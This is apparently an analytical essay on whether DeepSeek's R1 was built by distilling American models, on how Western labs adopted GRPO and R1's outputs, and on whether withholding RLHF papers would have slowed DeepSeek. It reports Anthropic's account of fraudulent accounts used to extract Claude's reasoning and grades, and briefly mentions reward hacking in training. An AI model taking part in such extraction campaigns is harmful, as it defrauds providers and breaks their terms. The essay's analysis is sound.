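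The memo is mainly about later models, though some accounts don't make this clear. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says that DeepSeek "continued to steal" over the past year, which implies that it had started earlier. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, cites the memo and a similar disclosure by Anthropic as showing that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of Chinese AI in 2026. But while evidence of what DeepSeek did after January 2025 makes the earlier accusation more plausible, it can't show how DeepSeek trained a model it had already released.

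### Anthropic's account

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed the accounts to the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.

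| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | use of tools, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | coding, use of tools |

DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the total, but its requests are informative because they resemble steps in reinforcement-learning post-training. In some, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, which would produce chains of thought for supervised fine-tuning. In others, it used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek also asked how to answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept.

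Anthropic doesn't name any DeepSeek model or date the requests. The grading requests look more like DeepSeek's later work than R1. For R1, DeepSeek had V3 compare answers in pairs, whereas the reward model for V3.2, released in December 2025, followed a list of criteria. This similarity doesn't show that Claude's grades went into V3.2, since many developers use such criteria. Even if all 150,000 exchanges had gone into R1, they would have made up less than a fifth of its 800,000 fine-tuning examples.

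Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and uses the episode to argue for tighter export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It is also one of the few parties with access to the logs, so its description of the traffic is more credible than its broader claim that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The logs alone can't establish that broader claim.

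### The US government's case

American officials and advisers took up the accusation in 2026. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign actors, particularly China, of industrial-scale distillation. His accusation was about the sector rather than R1. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he argued that distillation let these actors release products that looked comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

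The same month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told the House committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025 to create its model R1". That date is hard to reconcile with R1's release on 20 January 2025, when its training was already over. Mahmood also noted that a DeepSeek paper described how the company used external data to improve R1. Using external data does not necessarily involve distilling a competitor's model, and the R1 paper attributes the model's reasoning examples to DeepSeek's own models.

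The most direct official accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. The agencies state as fact that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, "including R1". They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired this way.

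The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "their R1 and V3 models". Most of the 12 didn't exist when DeepSeek released R1.

| When the model came out | Models on the list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
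| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |

The last two names don't exactly match any OpenAI release. "GPT-4 Mini" could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. At least eight of the 12 models came out too late to have contributed to the original R1, and three came out in August or September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The most likely explanation is that "R1 and V3" includes later versions, such as R1-0528 and V3.1. The list doesn't include o1, the model whose reasoning would have been most useful to copy when training R1.

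The abilities that the agencies say DeepSeek targeted are also a poor match for R1's mathematics. They include legal work, creative writing, question answering, coaching, and acting as an agent. NSA, CISA and FBI do say in their summary that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, and their list includes writing with chain-of-thought drafts. But they list mathematics for Moonshot and not for DeepSeek. If GPT-4o text did go into the original R1, it more likely went into the general examples, a small part of the fine-tuning text, than into the reasoning examples. The agencies published no logs or samples, so readers can't separate the evidence about R1 from the evidence about its successors.

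### The Chinese government's reply

US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026), but neither reply addressed R1.

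The official also told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's report notes that distillation is legal and common elsewhere, and that it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. This dispute is about a whole industry over nearly two years, so resolving it wouldn't settle whether the allegations about R1 are true.

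### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek's fullest written answer is in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers say they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. But they found that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learnt indirectly. They say they did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the "cooldown", the last part of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

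This amounts to admitting some debt to OpenAI's models while denying that it was deliberate. The admission is believable because people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, and any company that collected web pages in 2024 would have picked some up. DeepSeek doesn't estimate how many of these answers it collected or how much they helped.

V3's pretraining data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so any OpenAI text in it came from earlier models such as GPT-4o. Those models could write ordinary worked solutions but not o1's long chains of thought. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, so it could have learnt to imitate OpenAI's text only during pretraining. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero therefore learnt to reason at length without training on o1's output.

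R1 is harder to clear of the distillation allegations because it was fine-tuned twice. The January preprint left more room for suspicion than the revised paper does. The preprint listed "directly prompting models" for detailed answers with reflection among the ways DeepSeek had explored to collect its first reasoning examples, but it didn't name the models. The revised paper says R1-Zero generated the first drafts of those examples.

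Scientific American reports that, when referees asked about OpenAI's outputs during peer review, DeepSeek's researchers said R1 had not learnt by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. This is narrower than denying all distillation, since it doesn't mention examples from other companies' models or OpenAI examples that involve no reasoning. Neither has an obvious place in DeepSeek's description of its fine-tuning data. However, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a company policy statement, not specific to R1, that DeepSeek obtains some proprietary datasets from third parties under contract. A supplier could have used an American model to write its data without DeepSeek's knowledge.

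The researcher Huan Sun called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". This is limited praise, because publications rarely let readers verify where training data came from. Lewis Tunstall, the referee who couldn't rule out training on OpenAI examples, thought it was fairly clear by then that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning".

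The referees may have seen training data that the public has not. According to the revised manuscript, DeepSeek uploaded its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data as an attachment for the review and will release it publicly at an address given only as "xxx". Referees who read the data could have spotted crude copying, such as answers in which the model introduces itself as ChatGPT, but they would have been much less likely to discover who or what first wrote a well-edited solution to an algebra problem.

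### A test on a model older than o1

Qwen2-Math-7B is older than o1, as its public release date shows, so readers can assess DeepSeek's experiment with it without trusting DeepSeek's account of V3's data. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The similar lead on AIME 2025 is safer evidence, because that competition took place after Alibaba released the model, so the problems can't have been in the pretraining data.

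The experiment shows that this kind of training can work on models that have not absorbed o1's reasoning, whether from deliberate distillation or from web pages. The trained model also scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o on AIME 2024, so it is unlikely to have merely reproduced what it had picked up from GPT-4o.

DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B doesn't show that the model was free of OpenAI's influence. *DeepSeek-R1* says the choice of model ensured that it had seen no "reasoning trajectory data", but the model's release date rules out only text from o1 and later models. Worked solutions by GPT-4 had been available for more than a year. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training data for smaller Qwen models in a paper from April 2025. DeepSeek also doesn't report the Qwen base model's score before reinforcement learning.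 Alibaba's instruction-tuned version had gone through different post-training, so the 14-point difference between it and DeepSeek's version on AIME 2024 doesn't cleanly measure what DeepSeek's training added.

The experiment also doesn't show how DeepSeek made R1, because a small model's improvement can't show what was in a large model's fine-tuning data. R1's results on new problems don't settle the question either. R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release, compared with 80% for o1, so it hadn't just memorised o1's answers to old competitions. But a model that had learnt o1's way of reasoning from examples could also have solved new problems.

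To measure how much OpenAI's text contributed, researchers would have to pretrain a model like V3 without it and then repeat the reinforcement learning. At DeepSeek's published costs, the computing for V3 and R1-Zero would cost about $5.8 million. Removing the text might be harder, because web pages are rarely labeled with the model that wrote them.

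## What Western laboratories adopted from DeepSeek

DeepSeek also influenced Western laboratories, and some of this influence is easy to document because those laboratories have published how they trained their models. They could adopt the GRPO algorithm, use rule-based rewards like R1's, or train on text that R1 generated. Using GRPO or R1's text is a clear sign of borrowing, but using rule-based rewards is not, because Tülu 3 and earlier projects had them before R1.

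The best evidence of adoption is a laboratory's own report that it trained a released model with GRPO or on R1's answers. A replication shows that outsiders could make DeepSeek's method work, but not that any company relied on it. Maintainers who add GRPO to a software library evidently expect people to want it, but the addition is weak evidence of who later used it. Timing is even weaker evidence, because o1 had already shown that reasoning models were possible, so a Western one released after R1 may not have drawn on it at all.

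### GRPO before R1

DeepSeek published GRPO in the DeepSeekMath paper, almost a year before R1, and kept using it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions its earlier use in DeepSeek-V2, a general-purpose model from May 2024. Few Western developers seem to have followed. Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with PPO nine months after the DeepSeekMath paper came out. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for post-training, gained a tool for leave-one-out REINFORCE in mid-2024 but had none for GRPO until January 2025, the month of R1's release. Western programmers were therefore interested in training without a value model, but they could do it with leave-one-out REINFORCE, which Ahmadian and colleagues had tested at Cohere.

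The Allen Institute for AI, which led Tülu 3, switched from PPO to GRPO partway through its OLMo 2 series but kept its verifiable rewards. It trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, released in November 2024, with PPO. It used GRPO for the 32- and 1-billion-parameter models, which followed in 2025, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). R1's success probably prompted the switch, though that is an inference from timing. The paper's stated reason is that GRPO needs no reward model, but this must be a slip, because GRPO removes the value model.

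### Released models trained with GRPO

Three technical reports from the first half of 2025 describe Western reasoning models in enough detail to distinguish the different ways they borrowed from DeepSeek. They are Mistral's *Magistral*, Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron*, and Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*.

| | Magistral Medium | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
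| GRPO | Yes, with many changes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for correctness | Rules | A language model compares the answer with a reference | Mostly rules, adjusted for length |
| Reward or penalty for format | Yes | Yes, credited to DeepSeek | Yes |
| Trained on R1's answers | No | Yes | No, on those of OpenAI's o3-mini |

Magistral Medium is the closest Western counterpart to R1-Zero. Mistral applied GRPO to its existing model, Mistral Medium 3, without first training it on reasoning examples, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. DeepSeek's January preprint had reported 71.0% for R1-Zero. However, R1-Zero started from a base model, while Mistral Medium 3 was already a finished assistant. This probably helps explain why Magistral Medium followed instructions as well as Mistral Medium 3 did, whereas R1-Zero followed them poorly.

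Mistral changed much of DeepSeek's algorithm. It removed the KL penalty, weighted all the tokens in a group equally, raised the upper clipping limit to between 0.26 and 0.28, and discarded groups in which every answer earned the same reward. It credits much of this to DAPO and to Liu and colleagues. Mistral still subtracts each group's average reward, but then divides by the standard deviation of the advantages across the whole batch used for an update, instead of the group's own standard deviation. If a batch has two groups of four answers, one with a single correct answer and one with two, DeepSeek's formula gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 in the first group and 1.00 in the second. Mistral's formula gives 1.60 and 1.07, because both groups share a divisor of 0.47. In its tests, Mistral found no significant difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing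 by the batch's, and doing neither.

The Allen Institute made similar changes for its next family of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). It started from GRPO, added improvements from DAPO and from Liu and colleagues, and removed the division by the standard deviation altogether. Mistral and the Allen Institute both dropped DeepSeek's scaling by each group's standard deviation but kept its pairing of a group baseline with PPO's clipped ratio. The method they call GRPO is therefore close to PPO with a leave-one-out baseline, plus fixes that researchers in China and Singapore published after R1.

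A year after R1, Mistral was still using the Magistral recipe, its version of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method. It applied the recipe to *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of smaller models, after supervised fine-tuning, training first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning and then on general tasks.

Nvidia used GRPO for only the largest of its three Llama-Nemotron models, Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters and derives from Meta's Llama 3.1. The reasoning stage took about 140,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the 147,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data together, and raised Ultra's score on GPQA Diamond above R1's. Nvidia then used GRPO for ordinary RLHF too, running it for another 30 steps against a learned reward model for helpfulness. To teach Ultra and the mid-sized model to follow instructions, Nvidia instead used leave-one-out REINFORCE and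 credited Ahmadian and colleagues.

Microsoft first used supervised fine-tuning to teach its 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4-reasoning, to reason. It then trained the model with GRPO for 90 steps, on mathematics problems only, to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Each step used 64 problems with eight answers to each, for a total of about 46,000 answers, less than 1% of the number R1-Zero trained on.

| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
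|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.6% | 81.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 53.8% | 53.1% |

The AIME 2025 figures are better evidence than the AIME 2024 figures. Microsoft stopped at 90 steps because the model scored highest on AIME 2024 at that point, which biases that score upward. It also averaged AIME 2025 over 50 runs, but AIME 2024 over only five. Each competition has just 30 problems, so scores can vary widely between runs. In Microsoft's tests, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored from 30% to 70% on AIME 2025, depending on the run.

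### How the rewards changed

Mistral's reward is the most like R1-Zero's. An answer in the wrong format scores 0, and Mistral doesn't check it any further. The right format earns 0.1, and a correct result earns another 0.9. A correct answer without the required tags therefore scores less than a wrong answer with them. R1-Zero weights format and correctness equally, so it could give both answers the same score.

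Mistral also rewarded its model for staying in one language, as DeepSeek had done for R1. In early experiments, Mistral's models mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when a classifier judged that the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. Unlike DeepSeek's language reward, this bonus is all or nothing. Magistral Medium scored between 63.7% and 69.3% on translated versions of AIME 2024, up to ten points below its English score. DeepSeek had described its language reward in the R1 preprint five months earlier, but Mistral doesn't credit DeepSeek with the idea and may have developed it independently.

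For programming problems, Mistral tried giving partial credit for the share of tests passed. Fewer groups then had identical rewards, so the trainer discarded only a third as much data. But the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because partial credit encouraged faulty programs. Mistral continued to require programs to pass every test.

Microsoft chose a rule-based reward for the reason DeepSeek had given, that learned reward models invite reward hacking. Its main addition was to make the reward depend on length:

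- A correct answer earns 1.0 if it has at most 25,600 tokens, and less beyond that, down to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744.
- A wrong answer earns close to −1.0 if it is very short, rising to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens or more.

The second rule encourages the model to think for longer when it gets a problem wrong. During training, its wrong answers did lengthen faster than its correct ones. Microsoft also kept the division by length that Liu and colleagues had criticised, so both the reward and this division may have contributed to the pattern.

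Nvidia explicitly followed DeepSeek's format reward. Because users can switch Llama-Nemotron's reasoning on or off, Nvidia's version also checks that the reasoning tags are absent when reasoning is off. To judge correctness, Nvidia had a Llama model compare each answer with the reference answer, so it could train on questions with answers of a sentence or a paragraph, which a simple matching program could not have handled.

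Later models moved further from R1-Zero's narrow set of checkable problems. The Allen Institute extended its verifiers beyond mathematics to general subjects for Olmo 3. In the second stage of Ministral 3's training, a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the fraction of criteria met. DeepSeek had moved in the same direction with V3.2, which came out a month before the Ministral 3 paper. The similarity is too general to show that either company copied the other.

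### R1's answers as training data

Developers could also transfer R1's reasoning to other models without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this first when it fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. It released their weights along with R1's. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model trained directly with reinforcement learning.

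Two of the six distilled models were based on Meta's Llama. In Nvidia's comparison tables, the 8-billion-parameter one scored 50.4% on AIME 2024, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 10.0%. At 70 billion parameters the scores were 70.0% and 25.8%. Nvidia needed eight top-end GPUs to serve R1 itself, but a 7-billion-parameter model fits on a single consumer graphics card. Many Western users who ran "R1" at home or in a small company were therefore running a Qwen or Llama model trained to imitate it, and they benefited from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning without needing to use GRPO themselves.

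DeepSeek's licence allowed others to train models on R1's output, and Nvidia did so on a larger scale than DeepSeek had. Nvidia collected mathematics problems from an online forum, had R1 write 16 solutions to each, and kept the solutions that reached the expected answer. It also used R1 for code, science and general questions. The resulting dataset has about 3.9 million examples with reasoning, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Nvidia published the dataset, so other developers could use R1's output without running the model.

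The extra data seems to have helped. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% on AIME 2024 after supervised fine-tuning, 12 points more than DeepSeek's distilled Llama of the same size. In a separate programming test, Nvidia's results kept improving as it went from 25,000 to 736,000 examples. Imitation through fine-tuning brought Ultra close to R1, but Ultra didn't surpass it until Nvidia added reinforcement learning. Nvidia combined the two approaches in its later ProRL experiment, which started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and continued training it with GRPO.

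Microsoft also tested R1 as a teacher model. OpenAI's o3-mini worked about as well at medium effort while using fewer tokens, and it worked better at high effort. Microsoft therefore used o3-mini to write the answers to its 1.4 million training examples. It trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus using both these answers and DeepSeek's algorithm.

The laboratories disagreed about whether small models should learn by imitation or by reinforcement learning. Nvidia's preliminary experiments supported DeepSeek's view that imitation works better, which is partly why it kept reinforcement learning on reasoning for Ultra. Mistral got a different result with a 24-billion-parameter model:

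| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Magistral Medium | 65.4% | 55.6% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.8% | 51.9% | 46.4% |
| Both (released as Magistral Small) | 70.7% | 62.8% | 55.8% |

Mistral presents this as contradicting DeepSeek, but the two experiments differ in two ways. Mistral's teacher model scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 and DeepSeek's scored 79.8%, so Mistral's students had a weaker model to imitate. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had also already been instruction-tuned, whereas DeepSeek started from a base model. Still, reinforcement learning alone brought Mistral's smaller model to 65.8%, so DeepSeek's 47.0% was probably well below what reinforcement learning could achieve with a model of the size DeepSeek used.

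### Open-R1 and the software libraries

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the missing parts. The project also produced a collection of programming solutions written by R1, so it spread R1's text as well as its method.

In an experiment, Mistral fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million R1 answers from Open-R1 and a similar project called OpenThoughts, then applied its own reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning added more than ten points on AIME 2025 and brought the model roughly level with R1 in mathematics and code. Mistral didn't use this approach for Magistral Medium. For Magistral Small, it took only the questions from the two collections and had Magistral Medium answer them. Without Mistral's description, an outsider who found those datasets in the training pipeline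 might have wrongly concluded that Magistral Small had learnt from R1.

Adding GRPO to TRL made the algorithm available to anyone who already used Hugging Face's tools, but neither Microsoft nor Nvidia reports using TRL for these models. Microsoft ran GRPO with verl, an open-source framework from ByteDance, and Nvidia wrote its own implementation. A count of TRL users would therefore leave out two of the best-documented cases of adoption.

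### Inkling's architecture and its fine-tuning data

By 2026 Western developers were borrowing from several Chinese companies. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026), Inkling borrows the mixture-of-experts architecture of DeepSeek-V3. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. This borrowing is from the design of V3, which Amodei had considered more innovative than R1, and not from DeepSeek's post-training.

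Inkling borrows V3's architecture but not its weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines trained the model from scratch, and Raschka puts its pretraining data at 45 trillion tokens. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data, including text from Chinese models. The only source that both Axios and Weijin Research name is Kimi K2.5, from DeepSeek's competitor Moonshot. Neither V3's architecture nor Kimi's text is evidence that Thinking Machines used GRPO.

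### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the algorithms they use to train their leading reasoning models, so outsiders don't know whether any of them adopted GRPO. The release dates offer little evidence either way. OpenAI's o1 and an experimental reasoning model from Google both came out before R1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a month after R1, but Amodei had written in January that his company already knew reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked. A month would have been very little time to build such a model from DeepSeek's paper.

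Mistral, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Allen Institute all released weights for at least some of these models, along with papers on how they trained them. The known cases are a skewed sample because they come from organisations that publish their methods, and such organisations may also be more inclined to use published ones. Their reports show that DeepSeek influenced a substantial part of Western research, but not whether it influenced the companies with the strongest models.

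### What DeepSeek took in return

DeepSeek's later reports also show some borrowing from Western laboratories, though they cite little Western research on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* cites only one Western source for its reinforcement-learning algorithm, John Schulman's 2020 post on estimating KL divergence. It also cites OpenAI's o1 announcement and DeepSeek's own R1 paper as the releases that marked a turning point for language models. Its reference list omits the PPO paper, InstructGPT and Tülu 3, even though DeepSeek's formula still contains PPO's clipping rule. Researchers often stop citing a method's origin once everyone uses it, so the lack of citations doesn't mean that DeepSeek borrowed little.

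V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues had proposed this nine months earlier, and Mistral had since dropped the group-level division too. DeepSeek doesn't cite either for the change and may have made it independently. DeepSeek also found that a weak KL penalty, or none, could improve mathematics training, which matches the experience of Mistral and the DAPO team. By then DeepSeek was spending much more on post-training, which cost more than 10% as much as pretraining for V3.2, compared with about 5% for R1.

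DeepSeek still used GRPO in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but no longer for all of its reinforcement learning. It first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, with settings close to those of its earlier work. For tasks that are hard to check, it stopped using reward models that output a single score, which had been part of RLHF since before InstructGPT. The model being trained now also judges answers against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations.

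The larger change came after the specialists were ready. For V3.2, DeepSeek had fine-tuned one model on text from its specialists, then trained that model with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it replaced the mixed reinforcement learning with *on-policy distillation*. Here the student model writes the text itself, the teachers supply their own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards theirs. With $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_i}$, the student $\pi_\theta$ minimises

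$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight given to specialist $i$. The student gets guidance at every token, whereas GRPO gives a whole answer one advantage.

DeepSeek cites two sources for the post-training method it adopted. *MiniLLM*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, is only partly Western. The other source is a 2025 post by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, which used DeepSeek's architecture for Inkling.

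DeepSeek also changed how it calculated the KL divergence. Earlier work usually estimated it from the single token the student wrote, and used the estimate as an advantage in ordinary policy-gradient code. If there were only two tokens, and the student gave each a probability of 50% while the teacher gave them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence would be 0.51. But the estimate would be −0.59 if the student wrote the first token and 1.61 if it wrote the second. DeepSeek avoids this noise by comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in V4's vocabulary of about 128,000. Storing all those probabilities for more than ten teachers would take too much memory, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities from it during training.

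## Whether withholding the papers would have slowed DeepSeek

R1 uses methods from OpenAI's papers, so publishing them may have helped a foreign competitor. This criticism is most awkward for RLHF, which began as safety research meant to make AI systems do what people intend. If the RLHF papers instead helped more companies build powerful models quickly, they may have set back that goal.

Withholding the papers would have slowed DeepSeek only if they contributed something important to R1 and DeepSeek had no equally good alternative within easy reach. Even then, the delay would have lasted only until DeepSeek found a substitute.

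### The 2023 dispute over RLHF

Safety researchers were arguing about RLHF's side effects two years before R1. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI, where he led the 2017 project on learning from human preferences and later the team that applied it to language models. He had hoped to build up to harder techniques, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Those techniques also train models on expensive human judgments, and most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered such training impractical. He thought researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it fails.

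Christiano's critics said that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. He replied that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that the more important it became, the more certain it was that someone else would develop it. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which at 0.3% would be a little more than three days.

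One critic in the comments on the post put the effect much higher, estimating that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment and giving RLHF most of the credit. The critic also doubted that RLHF was inevitable. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other capabilities laboratory to set up its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

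Christiano thought ChatGPT's success owed more to its convenient interface and to how little the public knew about recent progress. He and the critic came closer to agreement when they compared totals. The critic put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic still expected each dollar of this money to speed up progress three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI investment.

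They had little good evidence on whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and only the second was trained with PPO against a reward model. But another commenter pointed out that OpenAI seemed to have trained the first on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so both models used human feedback. InstructGPT provides a cleaner comparison, because contractors usually preferred the model trained with RLHF to the one that had only imitated examples. This shows that RLHF clearly benefited users, but not how much it sped up AI research.

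The 2023 dispute was about the pace of AI as a whole. A paper could advance the field by only a few days and still save one company months of work, so RLHF papers could have helped DeepSeek a great deal even if Christiano's estimate is right.

### What DeepSeek could have used instead

PPO was a general algorithm for tasks such as robotics and games, not safety research, and OpenAI published it six years before DeepSeek existed. A policy strict enough to keep PPO secret would have covered most research on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had, or could have found, substitutes for much of what it took:

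| Published work | DeepSeek's use of it | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's clipped objective | Part of GRPO | REINFORCE with a group baseline |
| KL penalty | Part of GRPO | None needed for reasoning, judging by DAPO and Magistral |
| Reward models learnt from preferences | Last 400 steps of R1's training | More fine-tuning on examples |
| Study of reward-model over-optimisation | A reason to avoid learned rewards for reasoning | DeepSeek's own failed runs |

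DeepSeek would probably have lost little time without the PPO paper, since simple versions of REINFORCE beat PPO in Cohere's tests and clipping had no effect in DeepSeekMath.

The table somewhat understates how hard the substitutes would have been to find without the papers, because researchers found some of them by simplifying published methods. Cohere's team could remove parts of PPO-based RLHF because it had a working version to start from, and DeepSeek's researchers derived GRPO from PPO's formula. Without any of the earlier papers, DeepSeek's researchers would also have had to discover that reinforcement learning improves large language models, which may have been the papers' most useful finding.

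The work on learning from human preferences is the part of the published research that can most plausibly be called safety research, and R1-Zero learnt to reason without human preferences. Preferences mattered more for making R1 a good product, so safety research mostly helped DeepSeek train R1 to give answers that people liked.

OpenAI alone could not have kept all of this research secret. DeepMind co-wrote the 2017 preference paper, and in 2022 it published its own work on rewarding correct final answers. Anthropic published Constitutional AI the same year.

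### The four months after o1

OpenAI withheld the method behind o1, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1 was announced. This is only weak evidence that secrecy does little to slow competitors, because it is a single case and nobody knows how soon R1 would have appeared if OpenAI had published everything. OpenAI's secrecy was also only partial, since it revealed that the method worked.

OpenAI withheld only the last step of a line of research it had been publishing for seven years. The argument against publication is mostly about the earlier steps, which were already public. A supporter of secrecy could say that R1 came so quickly because the earlier papers had supplied its components. The 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1 also don't show how long DeepSeek needed to develop R1.

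Mistral had DeepSeek's preprint to work from and released Magistral about five months after R1, so it took slightly longer than DeepSeek had taken without a published recipe. The comparison is rough because the companies differ in many ways, and it doesn't show that the recipe was useless, but factors other than having a recipe clearly affected the timing.

Missing details can slow a team down. The DAPO researchers at first fell well short of DeepSeek's result with the same base model, but by March 2025, two months after R1's release, they had surpassed it by making their own changes. In this case, incomplete publication delayed a capable team by only weeks or months.

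### Base models, computing and staff

Anyone could read these papers, yet very few companies produced a model like R1. GRPO was public for 11 months before R1, and few Western developers used it. The papers were not enough on their own, though they may have been necessary.

Getting a strong base model was a larger obstacle. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models failed, and V3 cost far more than the post-training that turned it into R1. A company without a model like V3 could have started from Qwen or Llama, whose weights were public, but its results would probably have been weaker.

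Reinforcement learning also took computing power, though training the base model took far more. Governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas, because chips are physical goods that few companies make. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that American chip controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

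Skill is harder to measure, but DeepSeek's researchers had invented GRPO and trained a theorem prover with fully automatic rewards before they made R1. People who can do that can also fill many gaps in the published literature. Withholding the papers would probably have slowed universities and small companies more than it slowed DeepSeek.

### Export rules for published research

American law leaves the decision to publish largely with the researchers. The Export Administration Regulations control exports of many commercial technologies, but eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in the text current to August 2026, excludes unclassified technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm sent to journal editors or reviewers, in the United States or abroad, if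 the sender intends it to become public once accepted. It does not cover certain encryption software or files that a machine can use to make a firearm.

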